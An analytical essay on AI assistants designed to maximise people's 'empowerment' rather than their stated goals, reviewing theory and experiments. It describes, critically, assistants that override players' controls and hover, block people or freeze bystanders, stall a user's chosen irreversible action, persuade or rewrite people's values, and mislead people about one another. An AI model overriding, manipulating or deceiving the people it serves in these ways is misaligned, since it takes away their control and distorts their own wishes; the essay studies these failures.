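Their example of a robot that checks once before obeying comes from a model of a person who wants it to do either A or B but sometimes makes a mistake. Before the person says anything, the robot commits itself to a number *k*. It will act once the person has given the same instruction *k* times in a row, counting the original order and each confirmation. If the person contradicts the order at any point, they start again. Let ε be the chance of a mistake each time the person answers, and γ the person's discount factor for each step. The robot chooses the *k* that maximizes

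γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)].

The top line is the discounted chance that the person gets every answer right in one attempt. The part in round brackets on the bottom line is the chance that the answers are mixed, so the person has to start again. The results below use γ = 0.99 and assume the person makes a mistake one time in ten.

| Times the person must give the instruction | Chance that the robot does what they want | Score after discounting for delay |
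|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 |

The best choice is two, because a second confirmation would prevent only a few more mistakes, and the delay would do more harm than those mistakes would.

As a person makes more mistakes, the robot first asks for more confirmations and then for fewer. If the person is wrong only one time in a hundred, the robot obeys the first order. If they are wrong three times in ten, it asks for two confirmations. When mistakes are nearly as common as correct answers, it asks for fewer, because the person would too often contradict orders they had meant.

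This improves on the assistant in the station. The robot checks that Nadia pressed the right button and then does as she says, without judging whether the order is good for her power. She could use the robot to buy a one-way ticket or give away her savings. This is also close to JenniferRM's recommendation that a system should offer to help people gain power and ask their permission first.

However, the proof assumes that the robot cares only about the person's power at the moment when they are about to give the order, and that it has bound itself to obey. If the robot also cares about later power and is free to reconsider, it may not let a traveller go when she confirms that she wants to leave. She will have 0 bits tomorrow if it lets her go today, but still about 3 if it asks once more and lets her go tomorrow. The robot will face the same comparison tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep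 asking. Heitzig and Potham themselves note that delaying an irreversible action leaves people with the power to decide for longer.

The robot has a reason to promise obedience in advance, so the result is best read as an argument for building robots that keep such promises. It is weaker evidence that a robot will obey simply because it wants people to have power.

### Changing what people want

A promise to obey doesn't help if people no longer want to give the order. In the station example, a traveller who stops wanting to go anywhere scores 30 over ten days instead of 3, so the assistant gains by talking her out of leaving. Steiner worries that this incentive would make everyone's values the same, because a system devoted to a person's power would have reason to persuade or rewrite them into wanting power as an end in itself.

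Byrnes compares two things an AI system could do on Monday. It could gather resources and give them to someone on Tuesday, to use for the rest of their life. Or it could brainwash the person into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday onwards they gather more resources for themselves. Byrnes considers the first good and the second bad, and doesn't see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish them. If both plans leave the person equally rich on Tuesday, the plans score equally that day on a measure of the person's options. A year later, the brainwashing plan may well score higher, because under the first plan the person would have spent some of the money.

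Cannell replies that an AI system with more than human abilities would make more money by earning it directly than by turning someone into a better earner. That is probably true, but it answers only half of the objection. However much the system earns for Nadia, she will keep more of it if she doesn't want to spend it. The system can also earn and persuade at the same time, and persuasion may take very little effort. In the essay itself, Cannell describes using clever words to steer people towards greater future empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit". He expects such a system to eventually aim for deeper changes to people's minds, but thinks convergence makes those changes likely to be in their long-term interest. This assumes that power and values coincide in the long run, which the one-way trains give us reason to doubt.

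His other answer is that the system must find Nadia in the future before it can work out how much power she will have there. If it has changed her so much that she is a different person, her power is gone, just as if she had died. Steiner doubts that this protects much. A system searching for the most powerful future would treat identity as a test to pass. It would keep whatever the test required and could change anything else about her.

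The test would have to be fairly loose, because people change a great deal over an ordinary life. Someone who takes up a religion at 40 or becomes a miser is still the same person by any everyday standard. A stricter test could require that Nadia keep the values that matter most to her, but then the system would have to know what they are.

Cannell also denies that the system would have any reason to alter a person's long-term values, because a measure of power doesn't include them. At most, he says, it might have reason to change the person's discount rate to match its own. But this could be a large change, since a new rate could lead Nadia to put off having a child or making a one-way journey year after year, even if she never stopped wanting to.

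The strength of the incentive depends on the measure. Effective empowerment can reward a different change, making people less decided. When Nadia had two doors and always chose the left one, her effective empowerment was zero. If an assistant made her so undecided that she chose each door half the time, it would rise to 1 bit, although by her original standard she would choose the wrong door half the time.

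Heitzig and Potham's proposed robot is safer in this respect. It has no estimate of anyone's actual goals, so it can't set out to replace one goal with another. But for the same reason, if its work changed what Nadia cares about, it wouldn't count the change as a loss. The robot also uses a model of what people believe, and they warn that it might mislead people about one another when the truth would make their goals harder to achieve. Suppose two neighbours would each help to repair a shared road only if they expected the other to help. The robot could tell each of them that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about one another and what its own model predicts.

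The argument's conclusion is that raising a person's power serves that person, whatever they turn out to want. That includes wants an assistant has put there. If an assistant talks Nadia out of midwifery and into saving money, she then wants to save money, and by that standard the assistant has served her well.

Counting only the wants that Nadia would have had without the assistant's influence would exclude good influences too. If the assistant helped her get onto the midwifery course, and a year on the wards gave her an interest in premature babies that she wouldn't otherwise have had, that interest should surely count. A better test might be whether the earlier Nadia would have approved of how she changed. To apply it, the assistant would need to know what she wanted on Monday.

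## What have experiments with goal-agnostic assistants found?

An assistant that raises people's power may stop them from using it. This happened in a small way in the first successful test of the idea on real people, as far as its designers knew. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It received the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags.

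Du and colleagues trained two versions of the copilot. Both earned a reward for landing between the flags, and one also earned a small bonus for raising the player's empowerment. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so they instead simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely the end positions spread. Each person played 50 rounds with each copilot. Players landed 33 per cent of the time with the copilot trained on the bonus and 17 per cent of the time with the other. The copilot trained on the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

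But when they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing counts as a loss of power, just as boarding a one-way train does.

In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell replied that this result came only from a badly chosen setting, because the game is too short for landing to add to the pilot's power. If fuel were limited, a crash would kill the crew, and a mission lasting years began on the ground, the best way to preserve the crew's power would be to land safely, since landing would open up years of further choices. But if the crew wanted to land somewhere they could never leave, a copilot that pursued only their power would still hover until the fuel ran low.

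Choosing a good weight is also difficult. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept 0.001 because those pilots performed best with it. They could do this because they knew that the goal was to land. Someone designing an assistant for unknown goals would have no success rate to check the weights against. Neither copilot was fully goal-agnostic, since both earned a reward for landing and lacked only the location of the landing site. The study therefore shows that steadier controls help people land wherever the site is.

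### Blocks and kitchens

Du and colleagues also put a simulated person on a small grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The person wanted to reach a particular square, and the assistant could move the blocks. One assistant raised the person's empowerment, and another tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals.

When the person started in the centre with a block on every side, the empowering assistant succeeded every time. The goal-inferring assistant also succeeded every time if it considered only two squares and one of them was the person's goal. Its success rate fell to 50 per cent if it considered every square, and to 55 per cent if it considered two squares and neither was the goal. When it succeeded, it was faster. If one of its two squares was the goal, the person got there in 2.6 steps on average, compared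 with 4.8 with the empowering assistant.

In the failed trials, the assistant moved a block onto the square the person wanted, and the person waited beside it. Waiting gave the assistant no further clue to the person's goal, so the trial ran to its limit of 1,000 steps. An assistant that could ask a question would have avoided this.

The set-up also favours empowerment. Someone shut in on all sides can't reach any other square, so moving a block helps with almost every goal on the list, and the simulated person has no wishes about the blocks themselves. Moving a block is therefore close to a dominant choice, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives for every goal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about actions that help with some goals and hurt others.

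*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used harder versions of the same task, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. Its assistant learned to raise the person's effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. With two blocks, it did about as well as the older method but took longer to learn. With five or more, it earned clearly more reward than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

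The same paper then tested the assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human's role, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table shows the average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
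| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment came first in all three kitchens, scoring 21 to 40 per cent more than the random one. It also beat the assistant that inferred rewards, but that method worked badly, doing about as well as random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether knowing the cook's goal would have helped.

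In the cramped room, an assistant using the older method to raise a person's power left them with a score of 5.1, compared with 69.3 under random movement. Whether such an assistant helps therefore depends heavily on how its designers estimate power, even in a game where more power should help.

In the coordination ring, the best assistant waited for the human to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. This behaviour suits the simulated cook, whose only goal is to serve dishes. But the paper's Theorem 3.1, which links effective empowerment to reward, concerns an average over a huge range of goals, so kitchens with a single goal can't test it.

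### Doors and dead ends

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found that moving the goal can reverse an experiment's result. Their assistant helps another program, called the leader, by increasing the number or variety of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. The leader has already learned to go for an apple, but the assistant has no information about this goal.

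In one layout, the apple is behind a door that stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. With a long enough look-ahead and enough weight on the future, the assistant stood on the switch and the leader got the apple. In the other layout, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor. An assistant with a short look-ahead stood at the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader could have reached few squares from inside the corridor. With a longer look-ahead, the assistant stopped blocking the entrance.

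Looking further ahead did not solve the problem for the method that Du and colleagues had used. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran that method with look-aheads of 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only with look-aheads of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear only with 1 or 2, so only a look-ahead of two steps worked in both layouts. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate of power includes some of the assistant's own. Looking further ahead helped with one measure of power but did harm with the other.

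With a look-ahead of three steps, the older method opens doors but blocks corridors, so its success rate depends on the mix of layouts in the test. It would succeed in 90 per cent of cases with nine door layouts and one corridor, and in 10 per cent with one door layout and nine corridors. Neither figure shows how often the assistant would help real people, unless someone has checked how often their goals lie at the end of a corridor.

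Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and an assistant rewarded for the leader's choice did about as well as one rewarded for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three assistants protected the leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the assistants were trained on the leader's choice than when they were trained on the leader's own reward, perhaps because choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward mostly comes only when a pursuer catches it. Both games suit the measure. In tag, for example, a fleeing leader benefits from having more ways to run.

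Their most useful test for the argument is a resource-allocation task with no movement. Two simulated consumers each want two of three types of resource, and the assistant hands out one unit of each type per turn. The consumers failed to get something they wanted 34 per cent of the time when the assistant allocated resources at random, 8 per cent with an assistant trained on their preferences, and 7 to 8 per cent with assistants trained to increase their choice.

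Although the assistant appears to help without knowing the consumers' preferences, it could presumably learn them from the consumers' behaviour without being told to look for them. The measure of choice depends on what the consumers actually do, and a consumer never uses the type it doesn't want. If the assistant does learn preferences this way, the result supports learning from what people do more than it supports ignoring what they want.

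### Help with writing code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested an assistant that fills in predictable code and leaves the rest to the programmer. This study also involved real people, but the researchers first used a language model as the programmer, on 554 competition problems. This simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a few words of its own. The gains varied widely with the models involved. In one pairing, the programmer solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with the new assistant and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative. In another, the figures were 21.8 and 19.8 per cent, a gap within the margin of error.

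In the user study, 18 people each worked on a Python problem, simulating either a player walking across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had the special training, and the other was the same language model without it, limited to short suggestions.

Of the 18 people, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the alternative, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. They also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but with so few people, that result could easily be due to chance.

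This is good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the alternative made about 333 that were nearly twice as long. Testing a third assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions, without any theory of empowerment, would have helped show whether people preferred the new assistant because of its empowerment method or because it interrupted less. The reported results cover what people liked and kept, but not whether they solved more of the problem.

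The assistant also relied more on guesses about people's goals than the theory suggests. In the simulations, the researchers trained it on stretches of code that a language model rated at least 80 per cent likely, by the paper's formula. They lowered the threshold to about 6 per cent for the user study because people in a pilot preferred the result. A passage rated 6 per cent likely can still be the most likely continuation, but completing it is a guess about what the programmer means to write. The assistant's instructions also included the line "try to infer what the human wants". In practice it made short guesses about people's intentions and stopped before the larger decisions. That seems a sensible way to help a programmer, but it differs from helping people regardless of what they want.

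### Harm to bystanders

Most of these experiments include only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a bystander. The researchers generated 400 layouts on grids of 25 squares. Path-planning programs control both the user and the bystander, who walk to randomly chosen squares, and boxes can block either of them. The assistant works only for the user in every layout.

The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

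| What the assistant can do | Assistant that raises the user's empowerment | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27 to 96 per cent given earlier covers both kinds of assistant, and the highest figure belongs to the one that inferred goals. The researchers suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowering assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

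This is a point in favour of goal-agnostic help, at least when the assistant is strong. With the two weaker assistants, the differences between the columns could be due to chance. The empowering assistant also caused one kind of harm that the other didn't. When it could push boxes but not pull them back, it sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the round. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed to reach that corner.

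These percentages count a loss of any size, so they measure how often bystanders lose out but not how badly. The comparison with random behaviour is also odd, since a random assistant sometimes frees a bystander by accident. A comparison with no assistant at all would be closer to the choice people face when they decide whether to allow one in an office or a hospital.

As a remedy, the researchers had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 more layouts. The ordinary empowering assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them, and the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also led the user to reach fewer goals. The measure of power doesn't determine how much of one person's success to give up for another's freedom, so someone still has to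 decide that.

### What a fair test would vary

Newer work has not filled the main gap. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, from October 2026, trains agents to reach states from which they can carry out many skills. In Crafter, a survival game, this training led an agent to build a house. The result supports the idea that shelter and resources are useful for many purposes. However, the agents raise their own power rather than a person's.

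Heitzig and Potham ran a learning experiment on a grid in 2025 and called for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings. In their August 2026 paper, they announced a companion paper on estimating their measure at scale and testing it, but it does not appear to be out as of early December. So their measure, which deals best with blank buttons and people's mistakes, has had little testing, and most of the evidence concerns cruder measures.

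Above all, future experiments should test a wider range of goals. In nearly all the experiments so far, the person wants to get somewhere, escape or collect something, and more room to move helps with all of these. The existing tasks could include other goals with little extra work. A person on the grid could want to stay where they are, or to keep a block in place because it shuts out a noisy neighbour. A cook could want to learn to make the soup without help. To find out how common such goals are, researchers would have to ask people what they want before designing the tasks. They should then report the results for each type of goal as well as the average.

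Experiments should also test help that takes away some of a person's options. Several of the studies start with the person trapped, with almost nothing to lose. A fairer version would start with the person free and let the assistant open one route only by closing another. Researchers could increase the loss in steps, from nothing to a route the person was already using, and record the point at which the assistant begins to do harm.

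The designers should fix the look-ahead, the weights and the level of detail before they know which goals the test will contain. The lunar lander, the corridor and the coding assistant all show how much these settings matter. If researchers tune them until people land more often, they build their own knowledge of the goal into the assistant.

Du and colleagues found that inferring the goal worked better when the candidate goals were few and correct, and worse when they were many or wrong. A good experiment would vary how much the assistant can find out, from nothing at all to a plain statement of what the person wants. Raising power will probably do best when the assistant can find out nothing, and following the stated goal will probably do best when the person states it plainly. Nobody has measured how little information the assistant needs before following the goal works better than raising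 power. The test should also include an assistant that asks the person what they want, since language models can now hold a conversation.

Approval ratings would be a poor measure of success. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. It recommends interviewing users and following them over several sessions. Experimenters could ask people at the start what they hope to achieve, then check weeks later whether they achieved it and whether they still wanted it.

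Such a study would need far more than 18 people. If the assistant makes life harder for one person in ten, a group of 18 has a 15 per cent chance of including none of those people, and will most likely include only one or two.

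## Can a better choice of goals save the argument?

A defender of the goal-agnostic assistant can accept most of these objections and blame the list of goals. The assistant might do better if it counted goals people really have, or if it used power only as a limit on its actions. Each of the six main repairs of this kind makes the assistant more likely to help, but most also weaken the claim that it helps people whatever they want.

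### Counting what people already do

Effective empowerment leaves out most of the goals that nobody has, because it measures only the influence people have through their current behavior. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this measure as a way to help people reach the states they want instead of all possible states.

The drawback is that the assistant inherits people's present habits and limits. Suppose one in a hundred of Nadia's car trips is to the hospital, and the rest are split equally between work and her sister's house. Her choice of destination carries 1.07 bits of information. If the road to the hospital closes, the figure falls only to 1 bit. If the assistant replaced that road with one to a new supermarket, and she then drove to all three places equally often, the figure would rise to 1.58 bits. The measure counts this swap as a large gain because it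 gives little weight to options that people rarely use, however much they need them.

Options that people have never had are harder still to value. If a library has no ramp, a man who uses a wheelchair never visits it, so his past behaviour doesn't show that he would like to. An assistant that learns by trial and error might add a ramp and find that he uses it. But some options, such as speaking a new language, take months of practice to become useful, so a short trial would make them look worthless.

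### Using statistics about people

Heitzig and Potham would rather rely on statistics about human goals in general than on data about individuals. A robot that has no beliefs about Nadia's own goals can't be wrong about them. The designer could multiply each goal's term in Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power by the share of people who have that goal.

Somebody must then decide which people to count. In the midwifery example, withdrawing Nadia from her course lowers her chance of achieving her goal by 80 percentage points if she wants to be a midwife and raises it by 40 if she wants anything else. Suppose that one adult in a thousand wants to be a midwife, but that 80 per cent of students in the last year of a midwifery course do. Using the figure for all adults, withdrawing her raises her average chance by 40 percentage points, even more than the 28 points when all ten goals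 are equally likely. Using the figure for students, it lowers the average by 56 points. Nadia belongs to both groups, and both figures could be accurate. The narrower group is the better guide, but the assistant needs more information about her to use it.

Even accurate averages can be a poor guide to individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with the ranking based on everyone's preferences. With one common scoring method, the correlation averaged 0.04 and was close to zero or negative for 57 per cent of users. With another method, it averaged 0.43. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since one user makes far fewer comparisons than all users together. People may also differ less about basic needs than about chatbots.

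Heitzig and Potham warn that a separate list of goals could also be manipulated. A shoe company that helped write the list could enter 40 styles of its shoes as 40 goals. Weights based on surveys would reduce this problem, but the designer would still have to decide which questions to ask and whether to count cruel or self-destructive goals. That requires judging which preferences are reasonable. Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom.

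### Learning along the way

In Heitzig and Potham's middle course, the robot would learn people's goals by Bayes' rule and weight each possible goal by its current probability. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a goal double when the robot sees something that is twice as likely if the person has that goal as if she doesn't.

Suppose Nadia spends her evenings studying, and each such evening is twice as likely if she wants to be a midwife than if she doesn't. The probability that she wants to be one rises from 10 per cent to 18 after one evening, 31 after two and 47 after three. The third evening takes it past one third, where withdrawing her stops being a good bet.

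A designer could make the assistant learn more slowly by having it underweight each piece of evidence. If each evening multiplied the odds by the square root of two instead of by two, the assistant would need five evenings. If it ignored the evidence, it would withdraw her no matter how long she studied. Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliable outcomes also raises the threshold. With their favoured exponent, ζ = 2, leaving her on the course scores higher only once the probability passes 41 per cent.

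At full speed, the assistant would in effect be playing an assistance game. In this model, a human and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the human's goal, which only the human knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and tries to maximize their shared reward.

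*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's update after an action depends on the human's entire policy and not only on the action itself, so what the assistant learns depends on its model of the person. Nadia's evenings of study are evidence about her goal only if the assistant has some idea of how people with other goals spend their evenings.

Learning also requires a list of goals with some structure. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The player could see a plan of the house but the assistant couldn't, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. With a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness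 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned mainly by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed the others.

The assistant could do this because it had trained on houses, which have walls, roofs and foundations. If the goals had been random arrangements of blocks, one block would have given no clue to the next. An assistant that starts with random goals to stay neutral therefore learns very little from watching people.

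*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. It also warns that a reward function inferred from behaviour may stop applying once an AI system changes the person's surroundings. Suppose Nadia cycles to her classes because there is no bus. An assistant might conclude that she likes cycling and not tell her when a bus service starts. An assistant on the middle course faces both problems, and they get worse the more it relies on what it has inferred. Heitzig and Potham mention that the assistant could also unlearn what it has inferred at an adjustable rate. This would help when people change their minds, but fast unlearning would discard evidence of a goal that someone has had for years.

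### Power as a floor

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest another way to combine the two approaches. The robot would try to infer and serve its user's goals, but could take only actions that kept expected long-term human power at least as high as if today's level lasted forever. They warn that constraints like this may sometimes leave the robot with no permitted action.

This floor would not protect Nadia, because withdrawing her from the course raises her measured power. A stricter floor would forbid the assistant from making any plausible goal harder to reach. This is the dominance condition again, so the stricter floor is the only one of the six repairs that protects her actual goal without the assistant having to identify it, provided that her goal is on the list of plausible ones.

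The drawback is that the assistant could do very little. Spending £20 of Nadia's money on a taxi to the hospital makes it slightly harder for her to open a café. A designer could allow small losses, but they add up. If each action may lower the chance of any goal by up to 5 percentage points, 16 actions could take her chance of becoming a midwife from 90 per cent to 10. The designer would therefore have to limit the total loss as well as the loss from each action.

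The floor would also stop the assistant from buying Nadia a one-way ticket, unless it made an exception for things she asks for. With that exception, it is a sensible rule for what an assistant does on its own initiative. But it only prevents harm, and most of the assistant's help would come from following her instructions or working out what she wants.

### Learned values for the short term

Cannell suggested using learned values for short-term choices and power for long-term ones. There is good reason to balance short-term wishes against something else. *Who's in Charge?* warns that training AI systems for users' immediate satisfaction may encourage behaviour that weakens people's control over their lives in the long run.

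This combination needs an exchange rate between what people value and how much power they have, as well as a date at which the long term begins. Suppose the assistant uses Nadia's learned values for the next 30 days and her power for the other 335 days of the year. If she takes a one-way train today, she gets 30 days in the town she likes and has no power after that. If she stays in the station all year, she gets none of those days but has 3 bits of power on each of the 335 days, or 1,005 in all. The assistant will favour the trip only if it values one bit of power for one day at less than about 3 per cent of a day in that town.

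The general case for power gives no reason to choose one rate over another. The assistant could look for the right rate by observing what Nadia gives up to keep her options open. But it would then be learning her long-term values, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Protecting the least powerful

An assistant that counts only its user's power has no reason to spare anyone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* proves that a bystander ends up with less power if the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense often enough to outweigh any incidental benefits. Heitzig and Potham's remedy is their formula for total power, in which a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. They prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to zero, no gains to *k* other people who also had 1 bit can make up for it, provided that

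*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

The rule protects a person against the interests of one other person when ξ = 1, three when ξ = 2, and seven when ξ = 3. Heitzig and Potham describe it as protecting a person's "last binary choice," since 1 bit is a free choice between two options.

The protection is much weaker against large groups. With ξ = 2, the total goes up if one person falls from 1 bit to zero while five others rise from 1 bit to 2. To keep any gains to a million others from outweighing that one person's loss, the designer would have to set ξ to about 20. Someone with 1 bit would then count about a million times as much as someone with 2 bits, so the robot would ignore nearly everyone except the weakest.

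People with many options have less protection. With ξ = 1, the robot may take one option from such a person if it gives two to somebody equally powerful, or five to somebody who already has twice as many.

The formula also does not specify who should be included. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* urges care in this choice because power has historically been unequal. It adds that reversing a single sign would turn its method into a way to handicap political opponents. Since the total is built from individual scores, any fault in the list of goals also affects the total.

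### How goal-agnostic is the repaired assistant?

Choosing goals closer to human ones, and to one person's in particular, makes the assistant less goal-agnostic. But if its goals stay far from human ones, its success at serving those goals is weak evidence that it helps anyone.

If the assistant maximizes the average chance of success across Nadia's possible goals, weighted by their probability, that average can differ from her own chance of success by as much as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives her actual goal. With ten equally likely goals, the difference can be as large as 90 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than 10 points, the assistant must give her actual goal a probability of at least 90 per cent, and at that point it could simply help her achieve that goal.

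A defender could settle for an assistant that relies on what most people have in common. This design is reasonable for protecting health or teaching people to read, but it is likely to do worst for people with unusual goals.

### When inferring goals is worse

The defenders' best answer is that nobody can build an assistant that always knows what people want, so the realistic alternative to a goal-agnostic assistant is one that guesses and is sometimes wrong. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* cites research in which slightly wrong reward functions led to catastrophic results.

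Suppose a goal-agnostic assistant can give Nadia a 60 per cent chance of achieving whichever of her ten possible goals she has. A second assistant puts all its effort into the goal it thinks most likely. Her chance is 95 per cent if it is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. The second assistant does better on average only if it guesses correctly more than 59 per cent of the time.

Recent tests suggest that AI systems could fall on either side of such a line. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected four to six weeks of daily logs from 42 people, three quarters of them in the United States, and had 54 language models predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The models averaged 35 per cent with no information about the person and 47 per cent with the full log, with which the best model reached 55 per cent. When the models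 also received a profile of the person and a vague summary of their survey answers, the best score was 73 per cent.

With the invented figures for Nadia, the goal-agnostic assistant would win at 55 per cent and lose at 73. The real comparison is less clear, because answering a question with four options is easier than working out what someone wants from life. About half the events in the logs were also synthetic additions that contained clues to people's preferences, and four models that Zhang and colleagues tested without these additions did 2 to 11 points worse. But people might not answer such a survey the same way twice, so a perfect score may be impossible.

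In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues asked ten older models when a person would want help and why. The models' reasons matched the person's own less than 40 per cent of the time. An assistant that steps in at the right moment but misunderstands why the person wants help may well do the wrong thing.

Inferring people's goals gets harder when they have several at once or mention them at different times. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave open-weight models a person's plan for arranging blocks and asked them to name every goal behind it. On average, the models named them all in well under half of the cases, although a model could name most of the goals and still fail. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), no model scored above 50 per cent when it had to connect information from distant parts of a conversation. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included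 o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

So the comparison gives goal-agnostic help some support, but it is mainly an argument against overconfidence. An assistant that infers goals doesn't have to act only on its best guess. If it gives ten goals similar probabilities, it can spread its help across them as the goal-agnostic assistant does, and concentrate on one goal only when the evidence is strong. If its probabilities are accurate, inferring goals can't lower Nadia's average chance of getting what she wants, because the assistant can always choose the goal-agnostic action when that looks best. It does worse only if its probabilities are badly wrong, for example because her goal isn't on its list.

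An assistant is most likely to misjudge a person's goals when it has just met her, when her circumstances have changed, or when people with different goals behave alike. In those cases, help that doesn't depend on knowing her goals is safer if one obstacle blocks nearly everything she might want. Ignoring evidence about her goals is the greater danger when the assistant has to give up one goal for others and she has spent years on that goal or has said what she wants.

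The assistant can often avoid both dangers by asking. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* objects that questions interrupt people and can make an assistant tiresome to use. This is a good reason not to ask a programmer about every line of code, but a poor reason to withdraw Nadia from her course without asking, since she could answer in a few seconds and a mistake could deprive her of a career.
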